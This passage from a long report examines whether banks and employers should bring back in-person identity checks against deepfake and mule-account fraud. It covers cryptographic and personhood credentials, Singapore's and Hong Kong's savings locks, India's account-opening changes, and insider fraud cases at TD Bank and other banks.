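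The fraud rate should also count only frauds that get past the bank's other checks. British banks prevented £240.2 million of remote banking fraud in 2025, or 70 pence of every pound that criminals tried to steal. Losses fell by 27% to £104.4 million, the lowest since 2014, although the number of cases rose by 11%. UK Finance credits voice-recognition software with helping to push telephone banking fraud to a record low, though it notes that fewer people now bank by phone. Deepfakes had evidently not overwhelmed British banks' remote checks by the end of 2025, and a bank that assumed they had would overestimate f and call in too many people.

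The last term, x·H, is easy to leave out, because a bank sees only that a customer didn't come back. A new customer who gives up can usually try another bank, but someone who gives up on a benefit claim may lose their income. A later section gives figures for the US Social Security system. A bank will require too many visits if it ignores its customers' bus fares and lost wages, and too few if it can leave fraud losses with them.

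A letter can provide some of the same protection as a visit for less money. NIST accepts a code posted to a verified home address partly because it slows attackers and discourages high-volume attacks. A gang can't, for example, collect post from 10,000 homes. But a relative can open the envelope, or a thief can have the victim's mail forwarded, and neither has to appear before a clerk.

### One visit, many signatures

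A customer doesn't have to come back for every large payment if the first visit gives her a cryptographic credential. The official checks who she is and registers a key for her. This uses the same kind of signature as a passport chip, except that the secret key stays on the customer's own card or device, in protected hardware, and the bank gets the public key. When she later wants to send £20,000, the bank sends the payment details and a random number to her device. She checks the details and unlocks the device with a PIN or fingerprint, and the device signs the details and the number with the secret key.

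The state can issue such a credential on a chip ID card. Estonia's card, for example, lets citizens sign important contracts online. A passkey is a similar credential, stored on a phone, computer or security key, for signing in to a website. It works only with the site it was created for, so a fake banking page gets nothing it can use. Signing in doesn't by itself approve a payment, though, so the bank needs a separate signature that covers the amount and recipient.

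A key can't correct a bad enrolment either. If a deepfake passes a bank's selfie check and the bank then registers a passkey, the impostor has a strong credential in the victim's name. The first key should therefore be registered on site, as at NIST's level 3.

The attacker then has to steal the device and its PIN, or persuade the customer to help him. Security Today's *AI Deepfakes Force Fintech Identity Models Toward Cryptographic Proof* argues that banks should stop estimating whether a user is probably genuine and require proof that a particular key approved a particular action. That is good advice, but the article goes too far in claiming that social engineering can't get round keys held in hardware. Fideuram's chairman believed the order was real, so he would presumably have signed for the €95 million himself. NIST also warns that an attacker can trick a customer who is adding a new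 device into entering his code or giving him hers. Its rules make each code expire within ten minutes and require the provider to notify the customer separately whenever a device is added.

### Credentials that prove only that someone is a person

Some services don't need to know who a user is, only that he is a real person who hasn't already signed up many times. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential for this purpose. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The holder can then show a website that he has a valid credential without revealing his name or the credential itself. This uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to follow him, even with the issuer's help.

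The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. (A later section considers robots that might one day pass as people offline.) Adler and colleagues allow the issuer to rely on a passport instead of seeing the applicant in person, because the holder must have gone through in-person steps to get it. A single visit to a passport office could therefore support credentials from several issuers.

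A bank couldn't use a personhood credential to approve a house sale, because the credential doesn't show whether the seller is the owner. It is better suited to stopping one person from creating thousands of accounts. Like a visit to the counter, it makes fraud harder to carry out on a large scale, but the user doesn't have to travel each time.

People could still lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people pass the check and hand the account to a bot, if services put no limit on how often a credential can be used. They want credentials to expire or holders to prove periodically that they are the original owners. Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people for *Personhood Credentials*. Participants suggested similar measures, including periodic biometric checks and time-limited credentials, but disagreed about whether they would rather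 enrol in person or remotely. The sample is too small to show what the public would accept. Shorter expiry periods would make a borrowed credential less useful, but people would have to travel more often if renewal required a visit.

### When the device is lost

A customer who loses her only device can't sign anything, and the bank is back to judging faces, voices and documents.

A spare device avoids most of this trouble. NIST requires providers to let customers register several authenticators and recommends that providers encourage customers to have at least two. The customer adds the second while she can still sign in with the first, so nobody has to check her face. If she then loses her phone, she can use her spare security key to cancel the old phone and register a new one. Many phones also copy passkeys to the owner's Apple or Google account, so the passkeys reappear on the replacement,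 but the bank then depends on how carefully Apple or Google restores a lost account.

If she has no spare, no saved code and no trusted contact, NIST's rules send her back through identity proofing. If the provider kept a biometric sample or a good copy of her documents, it may repeat only the step that matches her to her evidence. If a bank enrols customers at a counter but uses a selfie for this match during account recovery, an attacker can report a lost phone and avoid the in-person check.

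Judging by the attacker's sum, recovery probably needs particular care. An impostor who fools a clerk about one payment gets that payment, but one who convinces her that he is a customer with a lost phone can empty the account, so his G is much larger. NIST's rules allow for long waits during recovery. The bank can also limit transfers for several days afterwards, which reduces what an impostor can take before the real customer reads the notice of the change and objects.

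Loss is harder to handle with personhood credentials. An issuer that keeps no link between people and their credentials can't tell which one to cancel. If it replaces lost credentials too readily, people will claim losses to collect extras. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry periods, to shorten the wait for a replacement, and several issuers, so that people who lose one credential can get another elsewhere. That may be tolerable for an online forum, but it would be a poor solution for someone who needs a credential to pay rent tomorrow.

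How often an honest customer must visit therefore depends mostly on what backup she keeps. Suppose a credential lasts ten years, a customer loses her device once in that time, and her backup works four times out of five. She would average 1.2 visits in a decade, one to renew the credential and 0.2 after losses. Without a backup she would make two. If the bank instead asked her to visit for each of four large payments a year, she would make 40. These figures are also invented, and a customer who can't afford a second device, or whose phone is often lost or stolen, would need to visit more often than they suggest.

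## Where visits have been required again

Banks have mostly brought visits back to stop mule accounts and to protect customers whom fraudsters have talked into paying. Few give deepfakes as the reason. Requirements range from a trip to a cash machine to a conversation with staff about why customers want their money.

| Scheme | Who comes, and when | What the bank checks | What the published figures count |
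|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted account opening, ICICI Bank, India | Most new customers meet a bank employee | The applicant and her documents | Fraud at all Indian banks |
| Money Lock, UOB, Singapore | A customer releasing locked savings goes to a cash machine | Her card and PIN | Customers and money locked, all banks |
| Money Safe, Hong Kong | A customer releasing locked savings goes to her bank | Her identity, and whether someone is deceiving her | Customers and money locked, all banks |
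| Banking Protocol, UK | Nobody has to come, but staff act if a customer in a branch seems to be a victim | Whether someone is deceiving her | Fraud stopped |

Some government agencies have also tried to require people to visit their offices again. A later section covers the best-known attempt, by the US Social Security Administration.

### India's return to assisted account opening

Indian banks spent years making it possible to open an account by phone in minutes. Applicants gave their Aadhaar number, a 12-digit identity number that the government links to a resident's photo, fingerprints and iris scans, and typed in a one-time code sent to their registered phone. The code showed that the number was real and that whoever was applying had the phone. A gang could therefore pay someone for the use of his number and phone and open an account without anyone at the bank seeing him.

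In December 2025 five large Indian banks paused fully digital account opening, according to bankers who spoke to The Economic Times. The banks were the state-owned State Bank of India, Bank of Baroda and Bank of India, and the private HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank. New customers had to take their documents to a branch or meet a bank officer at home (*Banks bring back in-person verification as digital fraud risks escalate*, 2025, a Business Standard article on caalley, a site for Indian accountants).

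ICICI Bank went furthest, ending its instant online service for everything except salary accounts and sending an employee to other applicants to complete the paperwork digitally. HDFC Bank disputed part of the story, saying that it still took on customers digitally while moving to a model that combined the technology with guided support.

The bankers blamed mule accounts and the penalties that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, had recently imposed for weak online identity checks. The article does not mention AI.

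Mule accounts were a large problem. *Mule accounts disrupt banks' deposit chase* (Kayastha and Ghosh, 2025) reports about 850,000 of them in just over 700 branches, or roughly 1,200 per branch. CS Setty, the chairman of State Bank of India, said that "opening a loan account seems safer than opening a deposit account", according to Mint's *Spooked by fraud, banks dial back chase for deposits* (2025). The remark is striking because a bank can lose the money it lends.

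But a mule account mostly hurts people who bank elsewhere, so the bank that opens it has little financial reason to be strict. In the year to March 2025, digital payments and cards made up 56% of the fraud cases Indian banks reported to the RBI, but only ₹5.2 billion of the ₹360 billion involved. Loans made up 92% of the money.

Penalties give a bank its own reason to require visits, although the fines were small. In March 2025 the RBI fined HDFC Bank ₹7.5 million for breaking its identity-check rules. In November it fined the bank another ₹9.1 million, about US$100,000, on grounds that included interest rates, a subsidiary's business and the outsourcing of identity checks, according to caalley's *RBI imposes monetary penalty on HDFC Bank for lapses in KYC* (2025). India's largest private bank would be unlikely to redesign its account opening to avoid fines of that size. The prospect of closer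 supervision probably mattered more.

Visits may also do little to prevent the use of mule accounts. A gang can still recruit real people to meet the bank officer, and a visit does not stop it from misusing an account that an honest customer opened years ago and left dormant. Bankers told Kayastha and Ghosh that gangs were increasingly misusing dormant accounts. Some mule accounts also need help from bank staff, which the next section discusses.

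### What Indian banks did in 2026

The reversal was already less clear by the end of December. *Banks tighten on-boarding with video KYC, experts explain why* (caalley, 2025), another Business Standard article, describes banks tightening their checks "without forcing customers back into branches". They were replacing the Aadhaar code with a live video call, in which the applicant shows identity documents to a trained agent, passes a liveness check and answers questions. The bank also records the applicant's location.

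The banks had practical reasons to prefer video. An account opened on a video call is fully usable from the first day, while one opened with only an Aadhaar code has limits until the bank has checked the customer in person. A call takes eight to ten minutes on average. Raheel Patel, a lawyer, added that the recording gives the bank evidence if the account later turns out to belong to a money mule.

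Both models were still in use in 2026. ICICI Bank took applications online, and a representative then contacted the customer to help with opening the account and verification, according to the bank's *Features & Benefits of Savings Account*. AU Small Finance Bank advertised accounts that customers could open on a video call, without visiting a branch, in a paid notice on Netindia123, *Which bank lets me open a savings account online instantly* (October 2026).

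In June 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, warned that criminals were using deepfakes to defeat video identity checks and account recovery, according to The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026). The criminals first persuade someone to join a video call, perhaps for a job or a date. They record the person blinking, talking and turning their head, then use the recording to make a replica that can do the same in a bank's video check. The centre advised banks to add software that detects deepfakes, but its reported advice did not include asking customers to come in person.

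A case in Ahmedabad shows why the phone number needs as much protection as the account. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Aadhaar Security in Ahmedabad Loan Fraud* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that police arrested four men over a fraud in which they used AI-made videos to get past Aadhaar's checks and change the mobile number linked to a businessman's identity. The codes then went to their own phone, so they could open a bank account in his name and take out a loan. A bank that relied on the code would have had little reason to suspect fraud.

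AI therefore explains little of what the banks did in December 2025. It became a better reason for visits only later, when some banks were choosing video and so giving up control of the camera.

The RBI itself has focused on slowing and monitoring payments. Its discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) calls account takeovers "negligible" and attributes most fraud to customers who pay under deception. Between 2021 and 2025, reported digital payment frauds rose from 260,000 to 2.8 million, and the money involved rose from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion, though the amount barely changed between 2024 and 2025. The banks' new checks came too late in 2025 to have much effect on these totals.

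One of the paper's proposals addresses mule accounts without requiring a visit. An account could receive no more than a set amount each year, perhaps ₹2.5 million, until the bank had reviewed why the customer needed more. This would make the account less valuable to a gang, though it would not stop the gang from opening one.

In November 2026 the RBI also issued final rules on how banks should freeze suspected mule money. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* describes the September draft, which gave customers 20 days to explain a flagged transaction and normally limited holds to 60 days. The final rules take effect in July 2027 and apply to existing accounts, including dormant ones that a check at account opening can't reach.

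### Singapore's Money Lock

A savings lock lets a customer choose an amount already in her bank account that nobody, including her, can move online. She can usually set the lock from her phone, but she has to go somewhere in person to undo it. Only the unlocking needs a strong check, because a thief who has taken over her phone gains nothing by locking her money.

Singapore's three big local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, launched Money Lock in November 2023, and other banks followed. *Money Lock feature*, from the national financial education programme MoneySense, gives the example of a customer with S$5,000 who needs S$1,000 for everyday spending. If she locks the other S$4,000, a scammer who gets into her account can take at most S$1,000.

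A UOB customer can lock money through the app, the website or a cash machine, and it keeps earning interest. She can lock more than she has, so that a bonus is protected as soon as it arrives. She can release the money only at a UOB cash machine in Singapore, and the release is immediate. If she locks too much, her card payments and transfers fail, though the bank can still collect her UOB mortgage and car loan payments. She also has to unlock any money she will need abroad before she travels.

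Other banks are less strict. Citibank customers can unlock their money at a cash machine with their physical card, and some can do so at a centre. They can also phone, and the bank reviews the request and contacts them within two days. A fraudster with a cloned voice could try the phone option, although the review gives the bank time to catch him. Trust Bank, a digital bank, lets customers unlock their money in its app and advertises this as less "cumbersome" than visiting a branch or cash machine, according to The Edge Singapore. This removes much of the protection, because a thief who controls the customer's phone may be able to use the app too.

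A cash machine normally checks a card and a PIN, not the identity of the person using them, so a grandson who has borrowed both can release his grandmother's savings. The machine works very well against a thief abroad who has only her passwords, because he would have to get hold of the card and send someone to Singapore to use it. He could no longer repeat the fraud cheaply, which is what makes remote fraud profitable.

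Take-up grew quickly. In January 2024, about 38,000 account holders had locked S$3.2 billion (Fintech News Singapore, *Singapore’s ‘Money Lock’ Safeguards S$3.2 Billion Across 38,000 Bank Accounts*, 2024). By the end of October 2024, 181,000 customers had locked S$15.8 billion (Connected to India, *Over 180,000 Singaporeans used ‘money lock’ feature*). By the end of May 2025, more than 350,000 customers had locked nearly S$28 billion (Fintech News Singapore). A month later, the total was at least S$30 billion (Chambers' legal guide *Fintech 2026*).

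The average amount locked has stayed between about S$80,000 and S$90,000 per customer, so the growth came from new users rather than from a few rich customers locking more. People under 30 made up only 15% of users in October 2024.

### How much Money Lock has saved

These totals measure how much money customers locked, not how much the locks saved. The closest evidence of the scheme's effect is a statement to parliament in early 2024 by Alvin Tan, a minister of state and board member of the Monetary Authority of Singapore. He said there had been no reports of phishing or malware scams involving locked funds, according to Caproasia. The scheme was then only a few months old and held S$5.4 billion. The absence of reports is also close to what the design guarantees, since the lock is meant to stop money leaving online. His statement would not cover customers who unlocked their savings and then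 sent them to a fraudster.

Those customers are the larger problem. In the first half of 2026, eight in ten scam victims in Singapore sent the money themselves, according to police figures reported in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026). Total losses were S$410.6 million. If the other two in ten lost as much on average, scammers took about S$82 million without the victim making the payment. That is roughly the most that locks could have saved by keeping thieves out.

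Losses fell by 18% from the first half of 2025, and cases fell by 14%. The police credited other measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to act against scams on their platforms, and the disruption of more than 47,000 mobile lines. Locks may have helped, but the figures don't isolate their effect.

A lock that must be released at a cash machine can still help a deceived customer a little, because she might reconsider on the way or meet someone she knows. But nobody at the machine questions her, and the fraudster can stay on the phone until she has finished.

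### Hong Kong's conversation at the counter

Hong Kong designed its lock, Money Safe, with that gap in mind. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA)'s letter to banks, *Enhancing Customer Empowerment in Anti-Fraud-and-Scam Protection through “Money Safe” Protection* (2024), required all retail banks to offer a lock by the end of 2025. They met the deadline, according to HKMA's *Retail banks fully launch Money Safe* (2025).

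HKMA's *Money Safe* describes a scheme that lets bank customers lock money in current, savings or time deposit accounts, including through the bank's app. Locked money cannot be used for cash withdrawals, cheques, transfers, direct debits or loan repayments. To release it, customers must go to their bank, where staff carry out a face-to-face "anti-scam verification" meant to give them time to stop and think. The bank must handle the request within three working days. If a customer cannot come in, each bank decides what alternative to offer, if any.

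Even the eight digital banks have to meet customers at a physical office, according to Ma's *All Hong Kong retail banks to offer anti-scam service*. During the trial, 3,200 people locked HK$1.6 billion, about US$64,000 each, which is nearly the same as Singapore's average in October 2024. About 20% of the Hong Kong users were 60 or older, and 7% were under 25.

The trial was much smaller than Singapore's scheme, which had 38,000 users within about two months of its launch, though a pilot and a full launch are hard to compare. Having to talk to somebody may put people off. As in Singapore, the figures cover how much money people locked but not how many customers changed their minds at the counter, which is needed to judge whether the conversation works.

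The HKMA's letter also addressed a fraud that a lock on savings doesn't cover. Fraudsters were persuading customers who didn't bank online to set up internet banking, then using it to empty their accounts. Banks with branches therefore had to let customers block online banking from being set up. To remove the block, a customer has to go through a check similar to the one for releasing locked money.

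### When the genuine customer wants to pay

A deceived customer passes every identity check at the counter, so only the clerk's conversation with her can protect her. In India's "digital arrest" frauds, callers pose as police officers, tell the victim that she is under arrest, and keep her on a video call until she pays. Indians filed 21,928 complaints about such frauds in the first eight months of 2026, involving more than ₹6.47 billion, or about ₹295,000 per complaint, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026). A victim who believes that the police are listening may be too frightened to tell a bank clerk the truth.

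In its discussion paper, the RBI says an interruption might help because fraudsters depend on urgency and constant pressure, and a pause gives the victim a chance to think without them. It proposes a one-hour delay on transfers of more than ₹10,000 to individuals and small firms, during which the customer could cancel. Such payments make up about 45% of reported frauds by number and 98.5% by value. Customers could exempt a payment or a payee so that urgent payments are not delayed, but the RBI acknowledges that fraudsters may persuade victims to use the exemption.

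A counter has the same weakness. The fraudster can tell the victim to say the money is for a new kitchen. The clerk has to decide whether a plausible story is true, and most customers who tell such stories are honest. Clerks who have asked 200 people the same questions are likely to start asking them as a formality, much as they stop noticing lookalikes when they rarely see one.

A clerk can probably help more by asking how the request reached the customer, whether she has met the person she is paying, and whether anyone told her to keep it secret than by asking what the money is for, because those questions are harder to prepare for. A clerk who asked about secrecy might have revived the Arup employee's doubts.

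The UK has the longest experience with this kind of intervention. Under the Banking Protocol, which began in London in 2016 and later covered the whole country, branch staff who suspect a customer is being defrauded can call the police and get a priority response. UK Finance credited the scheme with stopping about £45 million of fraud in 2020. That figure covers payments stopped on the day, so it may include customers who later paid the fraudster another way. Staff also miss cases or fail to persuade people, and British victims were still paying fraudsters from branches in 2025.

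Fiona Philipp's case shows that visiting a branch does little to stop a fraud once the victim is convinced. In 2018 she and her husband sent £700,000 abroad in two payments that she requested in person from Barclays. A fraudster had persuaded them that they were protecting their savings and helping an official investigation. Barclays phoned her before making each payment, and she confirmed both. When she sued, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) that a bank does not have to refuse a customer's clear instruction on the grounds that she may have been deceived.

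### Taking the decision away from the customer

Governments have since given banks and police more power to stop payments. UK rules from 2024 let a bank hold a payment for up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to the RBI's paper. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe they are dealing with a scammer. The police used such orders in the first half of 2026, according to a summary published with Chua's article. These orders protect people who cannot be persuaded, but they rest on a police officer's judgment, and a mistaken order does real harm by stopping an adult from spending their own money.

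The RBI has proposed a milder way to bring in a second opinion. Customers aged 70 or over, and all customers with disabilities, would name a trusted person who must approve transfers above ₹50,000. Payments of that size account for nearly 92% of the money lost. Someone who is not on the phone with the fraudster is much more likely to recognize the scam. Opting out or changing the trusted person would take 24 hours.

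Under the proposal, the trusted person might be unreachable when the rent is due, or might be the relative who is taking the money. The RBI also asks how a bank should verify somebody who isn't its customer, which is the original identity problem again. Ireland avoids some of these problems by giving the trusted contact no say over payments. The bank can contact that person only when it can't reach the customer or suspects abuse.

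According to Chambers, since October 2025 major banks in Singapore have blocked or held for 24 hours any transfers that would take more than half the money out of an account within a day, if the account holds S$50,000 or more. These measures do not require a branch visit, but Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore acknowledged in ABS (2025), a notice from the country's banking association, that customers making large transfers might face delays.

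Warnings can work remotely too. CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Singapore's police and banks had sent more than 3,300 text messages to over 2,700 customers they had identified as likely victims. The S$46 million works out at about S$17,000 per customer, but it is an estimate of what people would otherwise have lost, so it deserves some caution. Still, a text message costs almost nothing, and the operation reached people who might never have come to a branch. It had the advantage that the police and banks already knew whom to warn, which a clerk in Hong Kong does not know unless the bank's monitoring software has flagged the customer before she arrives.

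Visits probably help deceived customers most when banks use them selectively. The bank would use software to find suspicious payments, hold them, and ask customers to come in and talk to a trained member of staff only if they still insist on paying. With a lock like Money Safe, unlike with monitoring, the customer agrees to the conversation at a calm moment, before any fraudster has called, so she is less likely to resent it later.

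### Job interviews and password resets

Employers have also brought back some in-person meetings, for mixed reasons. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would add at least one in-person interview round to make sure candidates had mastered the fundamentals. Google is responding to people who use AI to answer questions on video calls, so the visit tests ability more than identity.

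The US Department of Justice said in June 2025 that North Korean IT workers had used stolen and fake identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies. Accomplices in the United States kept the companies' laptops in their homes, so the workers seemed to be logging in from inside the country. In an earlier case, the security-training company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean after four video interviews. He had applied with a stock photo altered by AI.

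A single in-person interview would stop a worker who can't enter the country, unless an accomplice attended in his place. The employer therefore has to check that the person who came to the interview is the one who collects the laptop and does the work. Taking a photo at the interview would help, and so would handing over the laptop in the office instead of posting it.

Companies face the account recovery problem when employees need their passwords reset. In July 2025 the household-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its IT help desk, over a 2023 cyberattack. Clorox alleged that help-desk agents had given new passwords to a caller without checking who he was, and put its losses at $380 million. If that is right, the attacker got the passwords by asking for them and didn't need a cloned voice. Two weeks before the lawsuit, Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks &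 Spencer, told members of parliament that the attack on his company that spring had also begun with impersonation.

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, advised companies in May 2025 to verify employees on camera or in person before resetting their access, at least for accounts with special privileges. The camera check is weaker because software can now swap faces live. Coming in is easier for employees than for bank customers, since many employees already work near the IT desk and a manager who knows them can confirm their identity. A company whose staff all work from home would have to mail a code, rely on a spare security key or pay for the employee's trip.

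## Fraud by branch staff

A bank that asks customers to come in relies on an employee to record who came. Clerks can make honest mistakes when they compare faces, and a dishonest clerk can also be paid to record a visit that never took place, pass customers' details to people who will impersonate them, or release accounts and cards that the bank has blocked.

Many of the best-documented cases come from TD Bank's American branches. In October 2024 the bank agreed to pay more than $3 billion in penalties over weak anti-money-laundering controls, according to Banking Dive. The US Justice Department said TD had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in customer activity, which let three laundering networks move hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. The bank says it has made strong progress in rebuilding its controls. TD's staff probably found it easier to cheat than staff at other banks,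 and investigators certainly looked harder at them, so these cases are better evidence of what a corrupt employee can do than of how common corrupt employees are.

### Recording a visit that never took place

*United States of America v. Jhonnatan Rodriguez* (2025), the Justice Department's charging document, describes how Rodriguez, a TD employee in Florida, opened accounts for people who weren't in the branch from November 2022 to November 2023. Customers contacted him on a free texting app, where he called himself Jorge, and sent photos of identity documents. They paid him $200 to $250 per account through a payment app. He opened the account, often forging the customer's signature, and texted back the username and password. If they wanted a debit card, he had the bank mail one.

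He took about $37,601 for about 140 accounts and other unauthorised services. That is about $269 per account, which is above his usual price, probably because the total includes the other services.

Rodriguez's customers paid $269, much less than the attackers in the invented example used earlier. There, a remote gang spent $1,000 for each success, and an impostor who visited a branch paid $500 and ran a risk of arrest worth another $10,000. Rodriguez's customers never stood in front of a camera, so they didn't have to pass even a selfie check like ABN AMRO's, which compared two faces. Generative AI can produce a photo of an identity card to send by text, so Rodriguez had turned a branch into a remote channel with almost no checks.

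Many buyers used their accounts for cheque fraud, which cost TD $71,666, or about $512 per account. People in Colombia laundered about $172,665 through other accounts that Rodriguez opened without taking bribes. He pleaded guilty in June 2025, according to the Justice Department's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Accepting Bribes*. He also agreed to forfeit the bribes and repay the bank's loss, according to American Banker's *Former TD Bank employee pleads guilty to insider fraud*.

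Oscar Nunez-Flores, who worked at a TD branch in New Jersey, charged more, about $500 to $2,500 per account. He opened dozens of accounts for shell companies, often with no customer present, and sometimes registered the companies himself. People in Colombia used more than 600 debit cards from these accounts to make over 120,000 cash withdrawals. The Justice Department's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme* puts the total at more than $26 million, or about $217 per withdrawal.

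Branch staff can also falsify records by leaving out a customer they recognised in person. Between 2019 and February 2021 Da Ying Sze, who ran a money laundering network, and his associates deposited about $474 million in cash at TD branches. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant manager in Manhattan, processed about 1,680 official bank cheques for them, worth more than $92 million. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 and name the person who makes them. Aquino knew that Sze was making the deposits but never named him, according to the Justice Department's *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*. In return Sze gave him gift cards worth just over $11,000. A judge sentenced Aquino to 46 months in prison in July 2026.

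An insider can also accept a customer whom an honest clerk would stop. In April 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against a former assistant manager at a bank in Alpharetta, Georgia. *Former U.S. Postal Carriers, Bank Manager, and Convicted Felon Indicted* (USPS Office of Inspector General, 2026) carries the prosecutors' statement. They allege that in February 2023 the assistant manager helped a woman in a dark mask open an account in a name resembling the payee's on a stolen $4.9 million Treasury cheque, and that the two then deposited the cheque. Two weeks later, they say, the woman returned in a surgical mask and drew two cashier's cheques for $150,000 each, and the assistant manager helped her open two more accounts with stolen personal details. The Secret Service seized more than $4.7 million of the money. The government still has to prove the charges.

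### Staff who invent customers without a bribe

The best-known sham accounts came from Wells Fargo, an American bank that pushed its branch staff to meet sales targets. Many met them by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, with no bribe from a gang. In September 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million over about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. The bank later raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts, and in 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

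These customers were real and already known to the bank, so the fraud did not involve impersonation. But it shows that thousands of employees will falsify records if their jobs depend on meeting targets. A bank that brings back visits and sets targets for how many identity checks each clerk completes could repeat the mistake.

In India it is harder to tell pressure, carelessness and bribery apart. The mule accounts mentioned earlier averaged about 1,200 per branch, and it is hard to believe that gangs fooled honest clerks that often. The Central Bureau of Investigation, which searched 42 places over these accounts in June 2025, said that branches had opened accounts without proper identity checks and that managers had not followed up alerts. Those failures could reflect either negligence or bribery. In the north-eastern city of Guwahati, police arrested two people, one a former IDBI Bank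 employee, for allegedly using mule accounts and QR codes to move the proceeds of fraud, according to The Sentinel's *Guwahati*.

Assisted account opening, which some Indian banks brought back in 2025, gives these employees more opportunities for fraud. An officer who meets an applicant at home works without a colleague or branch camera present.

### Selling customers' details

Between January and May 2021, Cheungkin Lam, a TD employee in New York, searched for accounts with large balances and sold the customers' confidential details to impostors, who used them to defraud the accounts. In 2022 he bribed an employee of another financial institution to falsify the records for a new account. According to the Justice Department's *Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Fraud Schemes at Two Financial Institutions*, he received at least $155,000 and enabled about $3.4 million in losses across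 both schemes.

Edward Low, another TD employee in New York, sold details over the same five months and processed some of the thieves' transactions himself. He took at least $26,700 and enabled about $484,572 of fraud. Low then got a job at another institution, which evidently didn't know what he had done at TD. There he took a bribe to open an account for a shell company, and his accomplices used it to steal at least $47,195 more. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

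Some insiders sell customer information for much less. Prosecutors accuse a former bank teller in the Atlanta area of stealing customer information that accomplices used to transfer nearly $1 million. She received little more than $1,000, according to 95.5 WSB's *Former metro Atlanta bank teller accused of stealing nearly $1M from customers* (2026). WSB-TV's *Ex-Metro Atlanta banker accused of stealing nearly $1M from customer accounts* (2026) reports that the transfers went to cryptocurrency accounts that her alleged accomplices controlled.

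Requiring a branch visit does little against this kind of leak. The thief can use the leaked details through the app, by phone or at a branch in another town, where he will know everything an honest clerk expects the customer to know.

### Releasing what the bank has blocked

TD's monitoring caught some of the cards that launderers were using in Colombia and restricted them. Leonardo Ayala, a retail banker in Florida, removed the restrictions. Between June and November 2023 he also opened fraudulent accounts and issued more than 150 debit cards to shell companies. The cards were used for more than 12,000 withdrawals in Colombia, totaling about $5.5 million. Ayala received just over $6,000, according to the Justice Department's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes*. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

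The teller did little to hide what he was doing. According to American Banker's *How a TD Bank teller laundered millions for $50 bribes*, he issued dozens of cards from Florida for a New Jersey business with no customer present, and the bank's systems raised no alarm. He also used his work email to deal with people who were not the account holders.

Gerardo Aquino (not Wilfredo), who worked at a TD branch in Hollywood, Florida, did much the same from April 2022 to November 2023. He opened fraudulent accounts, handed out hundreds of debit cards and overrode restrictions on accounts the bank had frozen. He registered 86 accounts at a single commercial address in Miami. *Former TD Bank worker pleads guilty to $4.8M money laundering* (Once, 2026) reports that about $4.8 million went to Colombia and that he took more than $8,000 in bribes.

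A clerk can also choose not to ask questions. In Valdosta, Georgia, a gang recruited people to open accounts at Truist Bank in their own names and hand over their debit cards. One member made fraudulent cheques using information he bought from a postal worker. Mariarlene Brown, a Truist branch employee, helped him deposit the cheques and ensured he could withdraw the cash. The Justice Department's *Eight Georgians Sentenced to Prison in Fraudulent Check Cashing Scheme* reports that a judge sentenced Brown to 33 months in prison and ordered each defendant to pay the bank $390,476. The account holders were who they claimed to be, so even a perfect identity check would have passed them all.

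### How little the bribes were worth

| Employee | What he sold | Bribes | Money stolen or moved | Bribes per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | Accounts for absent customers | $37,601 | $71,666 stolen | $525 |
| Low (at TD) | Customer details | $26,700 | $484,572 stolen | $55 |
| Lam | Customer details, a false record elsewhere | $155,000 | $3.4 million stolen | $45 |
| Gerardo Aquino | Accounts, cards, lifted blocks | $8,000 | $4.8 million moved | $1.67 |
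| Ayala | Accounts, cards, lifted blocks | $6,000 | $5.5 million moved | $1.09 |
| Wilfredo Aquino | Reports that left out the customer | $11,000 | $92 million moved | $0.12 |

Most of the bribe figures are minimums. The launderers paid far less per dollar than the thieves, probably because they already had the money and were paying for a service instead of splitting stolen money. The Atlanta teller, if the charges are true, got about $1 per $1,000 for helping with theft, so thieves don't always split the proceeds.

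The attacker's calculation described earlier also applies to employees. If an arrest would have cost Ayala the equivalent of $100,000, a $6,000 bribe was worth taking only if he thought his chance of arrest was below 6%. Presumably he did, or he didn't consider the risk. Penalties of up to 30 years in prison evidently didn't deter these employees, and a bank would probably deter more fraud by making it obvious that somebody checks on staff.

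### How insiders get caught

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), provides the broadest evidence on detection. It covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, including 439 in banking and financial services. The median banking case cost $100,000 and lasted eight months, compared with 12 months across all industries. Ordinary employees committed 59% of the banking frauds, with a median loss of $64,000, and managers committed 29%, with a median loss of $160,000.

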